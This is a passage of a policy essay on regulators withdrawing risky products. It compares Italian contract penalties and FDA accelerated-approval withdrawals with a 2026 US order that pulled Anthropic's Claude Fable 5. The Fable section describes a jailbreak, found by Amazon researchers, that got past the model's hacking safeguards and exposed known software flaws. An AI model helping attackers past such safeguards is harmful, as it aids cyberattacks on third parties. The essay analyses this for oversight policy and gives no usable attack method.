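If a company keeps a model internal, customers can't come to depend on it and outsiders can't train their own models on its answers. This doesn't prevent theft of the weights or another escape from a test. A few companies would also have abilities that nobody else had, and would face even less outside scrutiny than they do now. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

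Selling narrower products would reduce misuse by customers, but the full model would still run inside the company. Only stopping training avoids creating the more dangerous model, and a company that stops alone can't prevent its rivals from training one.

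## Whether a withdrawal will be ordered and obeyed

A company can switch off a hosted model within hours, but an official may first have to decide to order it. That official will usually have incomplete evidence and will face a company with good lawyers and customers who like the product. Officials sometimes have enough legal power to act and still don't use it.

### Late builders in Italy

Italian public works contracts include a penalty for late delivery. Under the law in force in the early 2000s, it was between 0.03% and 0.1% of the contract's value per day, up to a total of 10%. The public body that ordered the work could deduct the penalty from its final payment without suing. Even so, builders finished late on about 85% of the 40,521 contracts that public bodies in 83 provinces awarded between 2000 and 2006. The average delay was 153 days.

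Slow courts probably made many of these penalties an empty threat. A builder could sue to get the money back, and a civil trial took almost two and a half years on average. Meanwhile the public body had to pay lawyers and took the blame if a new kindergarten stayed closed until the case ended, so it was often easier to overlook the builder's delay.

Suppose a builder has a €1 million contract with a public body and owes a penalty of €1,000 for each day he finishes late. Defending the penalty in court would cost the public body €40,000, and it expects the judge to let it keep 80% of the money. It therefore expects to recover €800 for each day of delay, and would lose money by going to court over a delay of less than 50 days. A builder who works this out can finish 50 days late without paying the penalty. If slower courts raise the cost of the case to €80,000, he can finish 100 days late.

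The real effect seems to be smaller. Trials became longer in some provinces and shorter in others, so the same public body's contracts can be compared under faster and slower courts. When the average trial took 294 days longer, builders delivered about 7 days later, an increase of roughly 5%. A second estimate uses the number of judges and staff the courts had seven years earlier, which is unlikely to depend on how builders behave. In that estimate, the extra delay is about 27 days.

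These figures measure delays, so they support the explanation about unenforced penalties only indirectly. But slow courts mattered more for large contracts, where a builder's expert knowledge gives him the biggest advantage in front of a judge. Adding a measure of local corruption hardly changed the result.

In *Delays at the Border*, Decarolis, Mattera and Menon compared contracts on either side of the borders between court districts. They found that slower courts made the longest delays longer but the shortest ones shorter. On this evidence, weak enforcement does the most damage on projects that go badly wrong.

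An AI agency could end up in the same position as an Italian town council that has to rely on slow courts to hold a builder to a contract. If the agency expects a large developer to fight every order for two years, it may settle for a promise to do better, and the developer will know this when it decides how careful to be. The council can also withhold payment without going to court, which a regulator cannot do. Where trials were slow, Italian public bodies held back a slightly larger share of the price until the builder had finished.

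### Drugs on provisional approval

The FDA has much more practice at withdrawing products. Since 1992 it has run a scheme called accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that the drug helps patients. The company must show that the drug affects something reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size. It must also run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. Supporters of staged release want something similar for AI.

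Companies often finish confirmatory trials late. According to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had missed a deadline, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years. HCPLive reports a higher rate, with 54 late out of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021.

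Some of these delays are innocent, because patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug. But a company also has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales of the drug. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

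Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, gives the history:

- **2011:** The FDA approves Makena after a trial of 463 women. Fewer of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, but the trial wasn't designed to show whether their babies were healthier.
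- **2019:** The results of the confirmatory trial of 1,708 women come out, three years late. Of the women on Makena, 23.1% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 21.9% on a placebo. The FDA's outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal.
- **October 2020:** The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the maker asks for a hearing.
- **October 2022:** The hearing takes place, and the advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal.
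- **March 2023:** The maker, by now Covis Pharma, agrees to withdraw Makena but wants time to sell its remaining stock and let current patients finish their treatment.
- **April 2023:** The FDA refuses and ends the approval immediately.

The FDA had some reason to hesitate in 2019. Doctors had no proven alternative to offer, and a later analysis combining several trials found that drugs of this kind reduced births before 34 weeks in high-risk women. But the two years between the proposal and the hearing are hard to defend, because the maker could keep selling Makena during that time. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told Craven that a company should withdraw a drug as soon as a trial establishes that it has no benefit, but Covis had an obvious financial reason to keep selling Makena.

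In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval, and required companies to report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also sets out how to withdraw a drug. The FDA must give notice, explain its reasons and let the public comment. The company can ask for a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, appeal in writing, and request an advisory committee if none has already considered the matter.

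The first drug to go through this process was Pepaxto, a treatment for a blood cancer, whose confirmatory trial had suggested it might shorten patients' lives. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, calculate that it took about 7 months from proposal to withdrawal, compared with 30 for Makena and 11 for Avastin in 2011. This is an improvement, but the FDA's advisers had already voted 14 to 2 against Pepaxto about 17 months before the final decision. Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says* reports that Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer centre, said even the faster process took more than 60 meetings.

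By early 2024, the FDA had forced only those three drugs off the market under this scheme. Companies voluntarily gave up many other approvals, and about 13% of all accelerated approvals had ended by 2022. Some of these companies probably did so because they knew the FDA could force them to, so counting only forced withdrawals understates the effect of the FDA's power.

Faster withdrawal also does not fix weak evidence at the time of approval. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar who spoke to Craven, doubts that the reform would have stopped the FDA from approving Makena. The inspector general later reviewed 24 approvals in HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* and had concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite doubts among its own reviewers or advisers.

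Seven months is quick for a drug but slow for a frontier model, because people could probably download a similar open-weight model before the process ended.

Whether a product stays on sale during a dispute may matter more than the number of steps needed to withdraw it. Makena's makers gained from every month of delay because the drug stayed on sale by default. If a provisional approval instead expired on the day the evidence was due unless the regulator renewed it, the company would lose money by being late. This rule would be hard on patients taking a drug that worked but whose trial had run into trouble. It would be easier to justify for an AI model, because most users could go back to the previous one.

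### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model three days after its release. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) call this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, to defend their own software. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source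 close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of the safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials.

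An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on the Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security but not saying what it was. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

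Lutnick's letter covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but didn't order a shutdown for Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, which must have made the loss easier for most customers.

Sacks and Anthropic agree that the company didn't withdraw the model when officials first asked. It withdrew the model within five hours of receiving a formal order. Officials who want a reluctant developer to act quickly therefore need the legal power to order a withdrawal. Anthropic was also easier to compel than many developers would be, because it is an American company, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and controlled the servers. A developer abroad that had published its weights would have had less to fear from disobeying and would have been much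 less able to comply.

### Why the two sides disagreed

David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly gave the government's version. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

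Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It had seen the technique reveal a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model that has a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It also complained that the letter didn't give specific reasons.

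Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company tested them. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too.

Each side had an interest in its own version of events, and they were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was describing what the Amazon researchers had got out of the model, while officials seem to have been worried about what somebody might get out of it next. One official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models a threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos. A weak jailbreak of a very capable model could reasonably alarm officials more than the same jailbreak of an ordinary one, but only if it suggests that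 the remaining safeguards might fail too.

The government also mistrusted Anthropic before the jailbreak. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. More recently, Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, and officials suspected one of them of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

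Independent technical evidence is scarce. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the Amazon report, but Anthropic had shown her the report. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They were mainly worried about losing a tool for defence, and defenders have reason to want the best model available.

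Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota with less of a stake in the matter, thought the government's authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he explains that export law covers technology as well as goods, and treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it has done with advanced chips for China.

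The difficulty is that Fable's users receive answers, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it. One company sued on 23 June, but no court had settled the question by the time the controls ended.

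*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to using export controls, arguing that they work only where there are physical chokepoints. That seems a little too strong, because Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint. The problem was that the order depended on users' citizenship, which a server can't detect, so a rule about foreigners shut out Americans as well.

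### The return of Fable 5, and the missing threshold

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick said the negotiations had made "significant progress". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks, according to DW. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

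The model came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, but Anthropic gave no figure for how often. A programmer whose request triggers the classifier gets a notice and an answer from an older model, so each mistake is a fairly minor inconvenience, but there could be many of them in a popular coding tool.

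According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the old safeguards were already good, and the withdrawal led to a modest improvement but also more false alarms.

The original order is easier to defend than how long it lasted. Suppose a model provides 10 units of benefit a day, but would do 1,000 units of harm a day if someone had really broken its safeguards. Withdrawing it makes sense if the chance of this is above 1%. An official who hears an alarming report from a credible company on Thursday might well put the chance above 1% on Friday. But if a few days of testing lower the chance to 0.1%, the model should return by the same reasoning. Fable was unavailable for over 18 days, and the government never published the evidence outsiders would need to judge when it could safely have come back.

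Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic has since been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
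- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak would have scored low on the first question. A scale like this could have narrowed the argument to something testers can check. But companies that sell models are writing the scale, and it won't establish what score should trigger a withdrawal. A government has to set that score, preferably before the next alarm.

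The process, like the standard, was improvised. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. He also said that no other departments had formally reviewed it, since the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* makes a similar criticism and calls for public guidance on what the threat was and whether other developers should expect the same treatment.

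Secrecy made it hard to tell whether the order was motivated by safety or retaliation. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, responded to it by celebrating his department's break with Anthropic. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, and the government restored the model within weeks. But a developer that suspects it will be punished for its politics has less reason to report its faults, and the government relies on those reports.

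### Powers to order a withdrawal

The Commerce Department had to use an export law because Congress hadn't written one about withdrawing AI models. In the EU, two articles of the AI Act let authorities order withdrawals, one for AI systems and the other for general-purpose models.

| | US export-control letter | AI Act, Article 79 | AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials decide that giving foreigners access is too risky | A system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act | A model's developer breaks its duties, or an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk |
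| Who decides | Commerce Department | National authorities | European Commission |
| Appeal | Court review is very limited | National procedures and courts | EU courts |
| Penalty | Civil fines; for wilful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | Fines under national law, for most breaches up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
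| Status | Used in June 2026 | Applies from August 2026 | Enforceable from August 2026 |

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that suspects a system is dangerous first evaluates it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban the system in its own country. It then informs the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. Postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems also postpones much of what authorities could enforce under Article 79.

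Article 93 matters more for frontier models. Under it, the Commission "requests" a withdrawal and can fine a developer that refuses. The fine can reach 3% of annual revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can accept binding commitments instead of ordering a withdrawal. These steps would have given Anthropic the reasons and the hearing it wanted in June. But they would take much longer than an evening, so they suit a persistent fault better than an emergency.

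American proposals would create powers designed for AI. The House "kill switch" bill followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Senator John Kennedy planned his own in September. The revised FRONTIER Act would allow corrective orders, which could make a developer fix a model without removing it. The SAFE AI Act's outline includes emergency authority. Both acts were still proposals in early December.

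Corrective orders deserve more attention than they tend to get when the regulator's power is called a "kill switch". A regulator that can only shut a model down may hesitate, like the Italian councils, because the remedy is so drastic. If it can also order a new safeguard or limit access to one risky feature, it can act earlier and on smaller problems. Fable's new classifier was such a remedy, and a regulator with the right power might have obtained it while most users kept their access.

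The US currently relies mostly on cooperation. The executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, so a company could break it without breaking the law. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat of another letter like Lutnick's may well keep developers cooperative, but a court could remove that threat by ruling that using a hosted model isn't an export.

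A law could keep the speed of the Fable order and remove some of its faults. For example, Congress could let a regulator suspend a hosted model immediately on credible evidence of serious danger, require the regulator to give the developer written reasons within two days, and make the suspension lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Officials could then act on weak evidence for a short time, but would need better evidence to continue. In Anthropic's case, the suspension would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had persuaded a judge that Fable was still too dangerous to use.
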